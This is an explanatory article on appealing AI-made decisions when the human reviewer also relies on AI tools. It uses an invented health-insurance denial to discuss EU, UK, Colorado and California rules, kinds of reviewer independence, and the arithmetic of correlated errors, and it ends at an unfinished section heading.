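# Contesting an AI decision when the human reviewer also uses AI

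## How a contested AI decision reaches a human, and where AI enters the review

Insurers, employers, lenders, benefit agencies and online platforms use AI systems to decide, or to help their staff decide, who gets a treatment, a job interview, a loan, a payment or an account. People who are refused can often ask for a human to review the case. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such proposals, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some version of this right. Some versions let people opt out of AI decisions beforehand, and some keep machines out of certain decisions altogether. The version relevant to appeals is a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer.

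That right assumes that the human brings a separate judgement to the case. But reviewers increasingly work with AI, and the same paper warns that mixed human-and-AI deciders will blur the distinction between human and AI decisions. The journal article *How AI Can Learn From the Law* proposes that an algorithm judge every case first, with human experts brought in only on appeal. If those experts also relied on AI, no stage would include a separate human judgement.

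A *contested decision* is one that an AI system made or shaped and that the affected person has asked someone to review. The *reviewer* is the human who decides whether the decision stands. The *reviewer's AI tool* is any AI output the reviewer sees or requests during the review, such as a score, a summary, a draft, a search result or a chatbot's answer.

### One refused claim, from insurer to court

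In an invented case, Ellen Marsh, who has health insurance through her employer in the United States, needs an operation on her lower back. Her plan pays for it only after six weeks of physiotherapy. She did eight weeks at a small clinic outside her usual hospital, but the only record of it in her file is a scanned letter on page 212. Her surgeon asks the insurer to approve the operation in advance (prior authorisation). The insurer's AI system compares the file with the plan's criteria, fails to read the scan, and returns a recommendation to refuse on the grounds that the file shows no physiotherapy.

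A doctor or nurse at the insurer makes the first decision, at least on paper. *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* (Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues, 2026) notes that many plans must by law have a medical professional review every denial. This person sees the system's recommendation and can open the file behind it. According to *Internal appeals*, a page on the government site HealthCare.gov, the insurer has 15 days to answer and must explain a refusal in writing. Ellen may well not learn that AI played a part. Mello and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter of insurers tell doctors and hospitals when they have used AI, and that only half have a process for deciding when to tell patients. Yet 84% of the 93 insurance companies in a survey cited in KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) used AI or machine learning for some part of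 their work.

Ellen has 180 days to file an internal appeal, which asks the insurer to reconsider. Under the regulations for employer plans in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its federal rules), the reviewer must have formal responsibility under the plan, and can't be the person who made the first decision or anyone who works under them. The reviewer must give that decision no deference. If the refusal rests on medical judgement, the reviewer must also consult a health professional who is trained in the relevant field and whom the plan did not consult the first time. The reviewer must consider everything Ellen sends, including material nobody had at the start. She sends a letter describing her eight weeks of physiotherapy, but doesn't attach the clinic's letter because she assumes the insurer has it.

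If the insurer refuses again, Ellen has four months to request an external review, in which a doctor at an independent review organisation decides. States may run their own version if it meets federal minimum standards. Under the federal version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the insurer must have contracts with at least three such organisations and rotate cases among them, and it may not pay them more for siding with it. The reviewer considers the claim *de novo*, meaning without being bound by any earlier conclusion. The reviewer looks at Ellen's medical records, her surgeon's recommendation, practice guidelines and the terms of her plan, where these are available, along with anything she adds. The insurer must also hand over the documents and information it considered in refusing her, which could easily include a summary or recommendation from its AI system. The decision comes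 within 45 days. The insurer must by law accept it, according to *External Review*, another HealthCare.gov page.

If the outside reviewer also refuses, Ellen may still be able to sue. The judge usually decides based on the file from the earlier stages, which leaves out whatever the earlier reviewers overlooked.

Few people get this far. Mello and colleagues write that patients appeal only a small fraction of denials, partly because they struggle to understand the letters. Ellen's route is also longer than most. A rejected job applicant or a suspended account holder may have only one internal stage, or none, and the system's operator may actively resist the challenge. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) draws on research into dozens of real disputes to list the ways operators respond: they deny responsibility, play down the harm, withhold information, close off channels of communication,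 or delay.

### Five ways AI enters the reviewer's work

Human oversight of an AI system can range from approving or rejecting a finished recommendation to an exchange in which the person uses the system as one aid among several. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) describes this range for public benefits, and it applies to appeals too. AI can enter the reviewer's own handling of a case in five ways, and a single appeal may involve more than one.

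1. The reviewer sees the original output. The internal reviewer opens Ellen's case and finds "criteria not met" at the top of the screen, next to a score. Every page of the file is still a click away. But predictive models offer little information about what drove a particular denial, as Mello and colleagues note, so the reviewer may never see that the system could not read the scanned pages. The reviewer also never finds out what they would have concluded without the score.

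2. Someone runs the same system again. A clerk adds Ellen's letter to the file, presses a button, and gets the same recommendation. On the reviewer's desk this looks like a second opinion, though it is the first one repeated. The scan is no more readable on the second pass. A reviewer who relies on the result never sees page 212, or any reading of the case except the system's. Had the recommendation changed, the reviewer might not see why: Ellen's letter, a software update or plain chance could each account for it.

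3. A tool summarises the file. Three hundred pages become one, with the line "no physiotherapy documented" near the top. The reviewer may never see what the tool left out, and an omission leaves no mark on the page. Mello and colleagues worry that such summaries give medical reviewers preconceived notions of the right answer. They want insurers to attest that a medical professional assesses complex requests without an AI-curated summary and recommendation. The outside reviewers' own trade association takes a more relaxed line: NAIRO (2026) accepts AI-built timelines and a "first-pass synthesis" so long as a human makes the final determination.

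4. The reviewer asks a general-purpose chatbot for a view. The outside doctor types: is this operation necessary for a patient with leg pain who has not tried physiotherapy? The mistake goes in with the question and a fluent answer comes back. Since the chatbot has only what the doctor typed, the doctor does not see how the rest of Ellen's records, or the wording of her plan, would have altered the answer. The doctor may also have no way to tell whether the chatbot runs on the same underlying model as the insurer's system.

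5. A model drafts the reasons. The reviewer selects "uphold" and a model writes the letter. Here the reviewer may never see the gap in their own case. Someone who has to explain in their own words why Ellen's eight weeks do not count will probably go and look for them; someone approving a smooth paragraph may not. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) takes from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer the point that having to give reasons disciplines officials. Ellen can lose by it as well. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that an AI-written explanation should reflect the actual reasons for a decision, and not a justification composed afterwards to put people off appealing, while conceding that explanations by human officials have the same problem.

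AI text can also be in the file before any reviewer opens it, so a reviewer who never uses an AI program may still read a good deal of AI writing. Doctors use AI scribes that summarize visits in the patient's record, and patients and their doctors use AI to write appeal letters, as KFF describes. The term *reviewer's AI tool* includes this text because it covers any AI output the reviewer sees.

### Rubber-stamping and automation bias

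A reviewer can fail Ellen in two ways that people often confuse. One is *rubber-stamping*, which means approving a result without examining the case enough to find an error in it. A reviewer who spends ninety seconds on her file and clicks "uphold" has rubber-stamped the refusal, whether an AI or a colleague wrote the recommendation. *Meaningful human involvement*, from the ICO, the British data protection regulator, gives a real example from recruitment. Employers argued that their hiring managers were meaningfully involved in decisions, but the regulator frequently saw evidence that the managers focused on the top-ranked candidates and were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of those the AI tool had ranked low, leaving the scores to decide those cases.

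*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information shows it is wrong. It can affect even a conscientious reviewer, who might read the whole file, notice the physiotherapy letter on page 212, and assume the system had some reason to discount it. More time per case might help reviewers who spend only ninety seconds on each, but it might not help this one. Hiding the recommendation until the end might have led this reviewer to the correct decision.

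### Three kinds of independence

People who call a reviewer "independent" can mean quite different things by it.

*Organisational independence* means that the reviewer did not make the first decision and does not answer to whoever did. The appeal rules in Ellen's case mostly protect this kind of independence. The protection is weak at the internal stage, where the reviewer may work down the corridor from the first decision-maker and use the same software. It is strong at the external stage, where the federal standards for state-run reviews bar the reviewer from having any material professional, family or financial conflict of interest with the insurer, the patient or the treating doctor.

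*Informational independence* means that the reviewer forms a judgement from the evidence before seeing the AI's answer, or without seeing it at all. It does not depend on who pays the reviewer.

*Statistical independence* means that the reviewer is no more likely to err on the cases the first system got wrong than on the others. Suppose an outside doctor misjudges one in ten of the cases that the insurer's system decided correctly. If the doctor also misjudges one in ten of the cases that the system got wrong, the doctor's errors are statistically independent of the system's. If the doctor misjudges six in ten of those, the errors are correlated, and the appeal is least reliable for the patients who need it most. A single case can't show whether errors are independent, because that depends on error rates across many cases.

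A reviewer can have one of these kinds of independence and lack the others. Suppose the outside doctor has never worked for the insurer and has no stake in the result, but reads a summary of Ellen's file written by the insurer's own model. The doctor is fully independent organisationally, but not informationally, because the doctor is judging the model's account of the evidence rather than the evidence itself. Statistical independence is very likely missing too, because wherever the model misread a record, the doctor starts from the same misreading.

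In the reverse arrangement, a junior doctor reports to the medical director who signed the first refusal, but reads the raw file with the AI's recommendation hidden. This doctor has informational independence without organisational independence, and could well find page 212 but then hesitate to embarrass the director.

Even a reviewer with both may lack statistical independence. If the scan is too faint for software or a person to read, an outside doctor working alone from the original pages will make the same mistake as the system, even though neither influenced the other. The same could happen if the doctor learned from the same guidelines the developers used to train the model. Procedural rules about who reviews and what they see can therefore encourage statistical independence, but they cannot guarantee it.

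### Why anyone wants a second judgement

One purpose of review is to correct errors, and an AI decision can contain more than one kind. Diakopoulos separates a decision's explanation (the facts and process that led to it) from its justification (the norms meant to make it acceptable). Ellen can dispute the explanation because she did the physiotherapy. She could also dispute the justification by arguing that a six-week rule makes no sense for a patient who is losing strength in one leg. Better document-reading software might settle the factual dispute without a human. But to challenge the rule, she needs a reviewer who can see the reasons behind the decision and has the authority to act on them.

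People also want someone to hear them, and there is some evidence that job applicants value human review for more than correcting mistakes. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, showed 1,919 American job seekers pairs of imaginary hiring systems and asked which they would rather face. The researchers independently varied who made the decision, how often the system wrongly rejected qualified people (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether rejected applicants could ask for a human to look again. Offering that second look raised the chance that a respondent chose a system by about 16 percentage points. If people wanted appeals only to fix mistakes, this effect should have grown as mistakes became more common, but any change across the whole range fell within the five points either way that the researchers had set in advance as negligible.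 Having a human make the original decision had a larger effect, about 27 points, which was roughly as much as cutting wrongful rejections from 30% to 10%.

These were stated choices about hypothetical employers, and respondents learned that a second look was available but not how well it worked. Some may have doubted that it would catch more errors in a worse system. Wang and colleagues also cite older experiments in which people judged a procedure fairer when they could give their views, even if it was too late to change anything, which fits the idea that being heard matters in itself.

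Another consideration is answerability, which means that a person made the decision, can give the reasons for it, and has to defend them if Ellen takes the case further. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* describes contestation as "a credible second look". Its practical test includes whether the affected person gets an impartial reconsideration and an explanation that makes sense in the publicly declared terms.

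AI in the review threatens some of these purposes more than others. It could help or hurt error correction, depending on whether the reviewer's tool makes the same mistakes as the first system. A summary that repeats the first system's misreading makes the appeal nearly useless to Ellen, while a different tool that could read faint scans might win it for her. Being heard is more easily lost. If a model condenses Ellen's letter into a line and the reviewer reads only that line, nobody has read what she wrote, even if the line is accurate and the outcome correct. But a reviewer who reads her full letter and then asks a chatbot about the surgical literature has still heard her.

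It is easy to make a doctor answerable on paper, since a named doctor can sign the decision however much of the work a model did. It can be harder for the doctor to defend the decision when someone questions it. A reviewer who worked through the file and used a model only to tidy the prose can still do so, but one who accepted a summary, agreed with a recommendation and signed a drafted letter has taken responsibility for reasons they may be unable to explain.

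## What the law asks of the reviewer, and whether the reviewer may use AI

The federal rules for Ellen's appeal mostly cover who the reviewer is and whom they answer to. Newer laws on automated decisions focus more on what the reviewer does. They call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result, and for some real examination of the case. Almost none of them regulates the software the reviewer uses. The exception is Colorado, whose attorney general adopted rules in November 2026 that keep at least some AI out of the review.

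### Europe and Britain

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Organisations may still make such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

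The article does not define human intervention, or specify where in the organisation the reviewer should sit or what tools they may use. European data protection regulators filled part of the gap in guidelines they adopted in 2018. These require more than a token gesture. The reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and must thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything new the person has sent in. A reviewer who followed the guidelines would read as far as page 212 of Ellen's file, whether or not they also used an AI summary.

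In 2025, the Dutch data protection authority consulted on more practical guidance about meaningful human intervention. It warned against merely symbolic intervention and said that time pressure can make real intervention symbolic. These warnings address rubber-stamping more than automation bias.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of situations in which organisations may make solely automated decisions. The rewrite would let a company rely on the contract exception even where a human could have made the decision. It would keep the right to human intervention but still not define it.

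People whose posts or accounts an online platform removes have a separate right to complain to the platform under the Digital Services Act. All but the smallest platforms must run an internal complaints system. Article 20(6) requires appropriately qualified staff to supervise the decisions on complaints and bars platforms from making those decisions solely by automated means. This wording allows platforms to use AI, and it may allow AI to do nearly all the work, since staff can supervise decisions without reading each complaint.

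The EU's AI Act mainly regulates AI systems and the people who operate them. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. These include many systems used in hiring, credit and public benefits. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Article 86 entitles people to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. That could be very useful to someone preparing an appeal, but neither article gives anyone a right to appeal. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed to postpone them, until December 2027 for the uses relevant here.

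One rule in the AI Act seems to require independent judgements. When a system identifies someone remotely from their face or other biometric data, the organisation using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. "Separately" suggests that the second person should not just countersign. However, the act's preamble allows both people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the person operating the system. Both also start from the same machine-proposed match. If the system has found a stranger who closely resembles the suspect, both can see the resemblance, so the second confirmation may add little.

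Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, in force since February 2026. These let organisations use solely automated decisions more freely, except where the decisions involve sensitive data such as health records. In return, organisations must let people make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, a test that the hiring managers the ICO observed would struggle to pass. Anyone applying the test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. The articles don't say whether a reviewer who follows an AI recommendation is meaningfully involved, but ministers could settle this through their power to make regulations declaring that particular kinds of involvement do or do not count as meaningful.

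### SCHUFA and the regress

The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment in case C-634/21 offers a possible answer. A lender in Germany had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method only in general terms and argued that it just supplied scores, while lenders made the decisions.

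The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to a refusal almost every time. The judges also worried about a gap in protection if only the lender's act counted as the decision. The applicant could not then demand an explanation from SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, and would get little from the lender because it didn't know.

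Suppose the applicant contests the refusal, and a reviewer at the lender asks an AI tool for a recommendation and follows it, as this reviewer nearly always does. If heavy reliance on SCHUFA's score made it an automated decision, the same reliance should make the tool's recommendation one too. The applicant asked for a human but received a second automated decision. They could contest that as well, but if the next reviewer works the same way, they will receive a third.

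The judgment supports this step only by analogy. Its main argument carries over, because the court looked at what actually determined the outcome and gave little weight to a human's formal role at the end of the process. But the court was considering a first decision, and it did not rule on what human intervention after that decision must involve. Its concern about a legal gap also depended on there being two companies. The analogy is therefore strongest where an outside vendor scores the appeal and the reviewer follows the score. Where the lender runs the tool itself, there is no second company that might fall outside the law, and a simpler objection, based on the 2018 guidelines, is that the reviewer's involvement was a token gesture.

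The kind of output also matters. SCHUFA's score was a prediction about a person, expressed as a probability. A recommendation to uphold a refusal is reasonably close to that. A summary is further away, though leaving something out of it can settle a case just as firmly. A tool that polishes the reviewer's letter is further still. The court gave no threshold for drawing strongly on an output, so nobody can say with confidence where along this range the argument stops applying.

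It is also hard to prove whether a reviewer judged the appeals independently or copied the AI tool. Suppose a lender's tool is right in 95 of 100 appeals. A perfect reviewer who never looks at the tool will agree with it 95 times, and a reviewer who copies it will agree 100 times. A court that saw only the agreement rate would have trouble telling them apart, because they differ only in the five cases the tool got wrong.

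So the regress stops at the first reviewer who examines the evidence and could have reached the opposite decision.

### Colorado's definition of meaningful human review

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, applies from 1 January 2027. It covers automated decision-making technology, or ADMT, in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. It excludes content moderation, so it doesn't cover social media account suspensions. If an ADMT materially influenced a decision that went against someone, that person can ask the business for "meaningful human review", which the business must offer "to the extent commercially reasonable".

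The business picks the reviewer, who must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The definition then has four parts. The reviewer:

- considers the relevant primary evidence that is available;
- has training in how to conduct the review;
- does not default to the system's output;
- has enough information to understand what the output is for, its material limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it.

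This definition goes further than any of the European texts. Ellen's reviewer would have to consult the file itself, because the act requires reviewers to consider primary evidence. The act also bars them from defaulting to the output, which is meant to prevent automation bias. But the definition doesn't require informational independence. Reviewers have to understand the output, so they will normally see it, and the act doesn't require them to read the file first.

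The attorney general must write rules that fill in the law's details, and published a draft in August 2026. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would require the reviewer, "whenever feasible", to be someone who neither made the original decision nor works under the person who did. Upper management may not steer the reviewer, and the business must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The reviewer must also know the subject well enough for what is at stake. The reply to the consumer must give reasons specific to the evidence, not just a general description of how the system works. Under the draft, automated decision-making technology "may not assist in the Meaningful Human Review."

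The final version seems to have kept that sentence. According to the recruitment newsletter *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the attorney general adopted the rules on 19 November, and under them AI "may not assist" in the review.

### What the ban covers

Staney's paraphrase uses "AI" where the August draft uses "ADMT". Staney quotes only the words "may not assist", so "AI" is probably shorthand. The draft takes its definition of ADMT from the statute, which excludes any tool that a person uses "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information for human review". The clause continues with the unclear phrase "of administrative processing", which could narrow the exclusion. If the adopted sentence keeps the draft's wording, the ban does not cover a tool that only summarises or drafts.

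The ban therefore clearly prohibits few of the five ways AI can enter a review. The reviewer may see the original output and must understand it. A tool may summarize the file, and a model may turn the reviewer's reasons into a letter.

The same draft that bars ADMT from assisting also allows the review, where the system malfunctioned, to consist of fixing the system and making the decision again. These provisions are hard to reconcile unless a rerun on the repaired system counts as a new first decision. In Ellen's case, a rerun could work well if someone noticed that the software couldn't read scans and fixed it.

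The ban applies most clearly to a tool that reads the appeal and returns a new score or a suggested outcome. It would also seem to cover a chatbot that gives its opinion of a named patient's claim, since the chatbot processes personal data and produces information that guides a decision. But the statute also excludes conversational systems that nobody markets, configures or intends for consequential decisions and whose terms of use prohibit it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, complains that the words "configured" and "intended by a person" leave chatbot providers unsure whether the law covers them, and the reviewer faces the same uncertainty. On a generous reading, a chatbot whose terms forbid this use would not be ADMT, so the ban would not apply to a reviewer who used it anyway. A regulator could answer that the exclusion fails because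 the reviewer did intend to use the chatbot for such a decision, and that seems the better reading.

The statute also excludes systems that summarise information for human review, but only if they produce no recommendation, classification or other inference that materially influences the result. "Patient attended eight sessions between March and May" is a summary, but "No physiotherapy documented", placed beside a criterion that requires physiotherapy, is very nearly a classification. A business could therefore describe its tool as a summariser even if it effectively gives the reviewer the answer.

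For reviewers who use a permitted summary, the main protection is therefore the duty to consider primary evidence, but the draft doesn't make that duty easy to check. It requires businesses to record the evidence *available* to the reviewer, timestamps, the reviewer's training and a written justification. It doesn't require a record of what the reviewer opened or which software they used. Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed a comment, published as Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, asking for records of what human reviewers considered. Those records would supply much of the missing information.

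### When a business can refuse a review

The words "to the extent commercially reasonable" could make the right meaningless if businesses were free to interpret them. The August draft requires the business to show with specific evidence that a review would be unreasonable. Whether a review is reasonable depends on the type of review required, the size of the harm and whether it is reversible, the value of looking at the primary evidence, the size of the business, the cost and technical feasibility of the review, and whether qualified reviewers are available. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable when the harm is a severe and irreversible denial of a "basic human need". The business can rebut this by showing that the review is technically or financially impossible, or that it could not change the outcome.

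The reviewer's task can vary greatly, as the draft's examples show. In one, a property company declines to renew a tenant's lease because its system has counted several violations of the rental agreement. The company had investigated some of them and found the tenant not at fault, but the system's data did not include those findings. The company has to offer a review because housing is a basic need. The reviewer has to look at the tenant's new evidence, since running the system again on the same data would repeat the error.

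In another example, a shop's system refuses a customer a store credit card. The reviewer checks that the system worked properly, sees that the customer's credit score was below the threshold, and confirms the refusal. The draft adds that the reviewer need not examine the underlying evidence. This fits oddly with a statute that defines the review partly by whether the reviewer considers primary evidence. The reviewer would not catch a wrong credit score, so the customer would have to get it corrected separately.

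Once a request comes in, the business has 10 days to acknowledge it and 45 to finish the review. Staney gives the same periods for the adopted rules, plus 30 days to tell someone about an adverse decision and 15 to answer a request for more information. The August draft also required the business to suspend the adverse outcome during the review "where possible".

All of this applies only if the ADMT materially influenced the decision. As Staney describes the adopted rules, the state presumes that it did if the system produced a score, ranking or recommendation about the person and someone at the business looked at it before or while deciding. A hiring manager who interviews every candidate and also sees their AI scores falls under the presumption. The manager can rebut it with evidence of an independent analysis, sufficient time, relevant expertise and authority to carry out their own review.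 It also helps if the employer has sometimes decided against the system. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) gave another example of such evidence, a judgement that the decision-maker recorded before seeing the output. This is almost exactly informational independence, but here it is a way for a business to show that its first decision falls outside the law, not a requirement for the reviewer on appeal.

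### The argument over the Colorado rules

Business groups objected to nearly every part of this. In its September comment, the Chamber asked Colorado to drop the ban on ADMT assistance. As Crenshaw put it, "'Meaningful' should not mean 'exclusively human.'" The Chamber argued that the ban would make reviews slow and extremely expensive for companies with thousands of adverse outcomes, particularly in insurance and finance, where it described AI-assisted review as standard practice. (The independent review industry, which would handle the later stages of an appeal like Ellen's, also wants its reviewers to have AI.) The Chamber also asked Colorado to remove the organisational independence rule, because small firms and very specialised fields may not have a second qualified person.

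The practical objection about small firms is a good one, though "whenever feasible" already partly addresses it. The legal objection is weaker. The Chamber contended that the statute requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision, but that leaves out half of the statutory definition, including the duty to consider primary evidence and the bar on defaulting to the output. The statute contains neither the ban on getting a new recommendation from a machine nor the rule about subordinates. However, the legislature told the attorney general to clarify and implement the right, and the ban is at least a plausible way to stop reviewers from defaulting to a machine's output.

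The Chamber had a stronger objection to a sentence in the draft under which a full reversal "indicates that human review was meaningful". Readers could infer that a reviewer who upholds a decision didn't try. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, made a similar complaint in October about a revised version of the presumption, which then depended partly on whether the output was consistent with the outcome. That version would apply to a trained person who independently reached the same answer as the system, and this would happen more often with a more accurate system. The SCHUFA argument has the same problem of proof. The adopted presumption, as Staney quotes it, depends on whether the decision-maker saw the output.

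SIFMA's *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), from the securities industry, accepted the 10- and 45-day deadlines. But SIFMA wanted "competence and authority — not organizational separation" to be the test of a reviewer. It also asked that businesses be allowed to refuse reviews of some high-volume decisions, such as rejected job and credit card applications, if they had clearly disclosed the criteria for rejection. This would almost entirely remove those applicants' right to a review. Disclosed criteria help someone who wants to dispute the rule but do little for someone whose file the system misread, and businesses are most likely to let a system decide alone when decisions are high-volume. NetChoice, a technology trade group, made the milder request that volume, cost, company size and the supply of qualified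 reviewers all count in deciding what is reasonable. The August draft already included most of these factors.

Several groups mainly wanted more time to comply. AFSA (2026), which represents lenders, asked for nine to twelve months. It said that no company could responsibly build, in a matter of weeks, a review function with qualified reviewers who have access to primary evidence. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that technology, banking and other business groups also asked for more time at the public hearing on 26 October and warned of conflicts with existing laws.

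By contrast, the July comments of EPIC, CFA and Fairplay (2026), three American advocacy groups, applauded the attorney general for using the power to make rules that protect consumers. In October the three groups filed further comments calling for stronger rules, and EPIC, a privacy group, sent one of its lawyers to testify at the hearing. Thornhill's comment responds most directly to the businesses' view of review as a cost. It argues that an invitation to appeal is not enough, because people also need to be able to identify the grounds of a decision and investigate what may be wrong with it. On that view, the expensive parts of the rules, such as specific reasons and records of the review, make the right to appeal usable.

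### Whether Colorado can enforce any of it

Only the attorney general can enforce the law. Staney reports that businesses get 60 days to fix a violation, that there is no new private right to sue, and that the adopted rules were not yet formally final in early December.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 law in court in April 2026, and enforcement stopped on 27 April. KPA, a compliance company, says a federal court issued a temporary restraining order, while Tech Jack Solutions, another vendor, says the attorney general agreed to a stay. KPA also thinks the lawsuit lost its immediate practical effect when the new statute replaced the challenged law. But Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended, and Staney wrote in December that the hold will last until two weeks after the judge rules.

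The later reports probably describe the position better, but businesses haven't treated the hold as a reprieve. In late October the Chamber was still asking for a one-year grace period and complaining that the attorney general had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt. With that focus, the attorney general would be unlikely to start with a reviewer who asked a chatbot for a second opinion in January without telling anyone.

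### California's different approach

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law but treat the system's output differently. They apply only if a business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that human involvement requires a person to know how to interpret and use the output, to review and analyse it along with any other relevant information, and to have authority to make or change the decision on that basis. A business covered by the rules must let people either opt out of the system or appeal to a human who can overturn the result. There are exceptions, including one for some hiring and admissions tools.

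Colorado's law requires the reviewer to understand the output and then keep further machine judgement out of the review. In California, skill at using the output is part of the test for whether the human's involvement counts. This test makes sense if reviewers usually go wrong through ignorance, as when a manager treats a score of 62 as a fail because it looks like an exam mark, but less sense if the usual problem is automation bias. Learning to read scores fluently may well make someone better at spotting a strange one, or may just make them more comfortable relying on scores.

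California's approach does have one advantage over the European texts, because the regress argument hardly needs SCHUFA there. If a reviewer takes a new AI recommendation on an appeal and approves it without analysing anything, the reviewer has failed the test for human involvement, and the business has arguably used an automated system to decide the appeal as well. This argument follows directly from the definition and depends on what the reviewer did, so there is no need to show how strongly they relied on the tool.

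### Should people have this right at all?

All these laws rest on the assumption that a human decision is worth having. Aziz Huq, an American law professor, examined that assumption in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) and concluded that no general argument for such a right succeeds. He considered accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the worry that machines don't treat people as individuals, and harms to third parties. Human decision-makers also make errors, give poor reasons and sort people into crude categories. Huq would generally prefer a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision, meaning one whose predictions match what actually happens.

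A system could be perfectly calibrated for tenants with three recorded violations and still be wrong about the Colorado tenant, whom the company had cleared of two. Calibration is measured across many cases, so it doesn't help someone whose record leaves out the fact that matters. A fair answer from Huq's side is to correct the record and run the system again. The August draft provides for a rerun when a consumer has had their data corrected. But a rerun works only for facts the system can take as input. If it counts violations and has no field for the result of an investigation, a person has to notice that the result matters.

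Another defence of the right doesn't depend on accuracy. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019) that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgement themselves. A judge can imagine being the defendant and could one day be one, which is never true of a machine, however good its predictions. Critics can reply that this is little comfort to someone whom a sympathetic human has wrongly refused, and that many human officials will never apply for the benefits they hand out.

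The two positions lead to different views of the reviewer's AI tool. If the point of a human decision is accuracy, a ban like Colorado's is justified only if reviewers make fewer errors without the tool, which is an empirical question. The ban needs no such evidence if the point is to have a fellow citizen do the judging, because a reviewer who passes the judgement on to a model denies the appellant what they were owed, even if the model is right.

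## Theory: what a second look is worth when both looks can share an error

If accuracy is the reason for wanting a human decision, the answer to the dispute over Colorado's ban depends on whether reviewers make fewer mistakes with or without an AI tool. Some arithmetic shows that, for someone like Ellen, the reviewer's overall accuracy matters less than how often the reviewer is right about the cases the first system got wrong.

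### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose an insurer's system decides every case and a reviewer then decides every case again. The system errs on a share e₁ of cases and the reviewer on a share e₂. Their *error correlation*, r, measures how far they tend to be wrong on the same cases. It is 0 if their errors are unrelated, and 1 if they always err together. The share of all cases that both get wrong is

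e₁e₂ + r√(e₁(1 − e₁) · e₂(1 − e₂))

With both error rates at 10%, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%. So 1% of all cases are still wrong after the review if r is 0, and 6.4% are if r is 0.6. Out of 1,000 cases, the system gets 100 wrong. The independent reviewer (r = 0) corrects 90 of these and the correlated reviewer (r = 0.6) corrects 36. The two reviewers are equally accurate overall, but their *catch rates*, the share of wrong decisions put before them that they reverse, are 90% and 36%.

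The independent reviewer also reverses 90 of the 900 correct decisions, while the correlated one reverses only 36, so each ends up with exactly 100 wrong decisions. More generally, Bui and Mai (2026) show in *Who Should Verify?* that if the reviewer's answer always replaces the original, the change in accuracy is the difference between the two error rates, regardless of how much their errors overlap. If everyone got a review and all mistakes were equally bad, error correlation would make no difference overall.

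But people mostly appeal when they think a decision is wrong, and some of them know it is. If half of the 100 people with wrong decisions appeal, and a tenth of the 900 with correct ones, the independent reviewer now corrects 45 decisions and spoils 9, for a net gain of 36. The correlated reviewer corrects 18 and spoils about 4, for a net gain of 14. Independence is therefore worth more when appeals are more concentrated among wrong decisions. It is also worth more if wrongly refusing an operation is worse than wrongly paying for one.

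A faint scan can mislead both the system and the reviewer, even when they work separately. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) applies Eckhardt and Lee's older model of software failures, in which some cases are harder than others for everyone. For example, if one file in ten contains faint scans, and the system and the reviewer each misjudge 55% of those files and 5% of the rest, each would be wrong on 10% of files overall. Both would be wrong on 3.25% of files, over three times the 1% expected if their errors were fully independent.

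If the system errs on 10% of cases and the reviewer on 20%, the correlation between their errors (r) cannot exceed 0.67, and at that value the reviewer misses every one of the system's errors. The correlation can also be negative, if the reviewer is especially good at the cases the system tends to get wrong. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, show that when a person's errors and an AI's are negatively correlated, the person can use the AI's predictions in ways that guarantee better expected results.

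### What the reviewer's tool does to the catch rate

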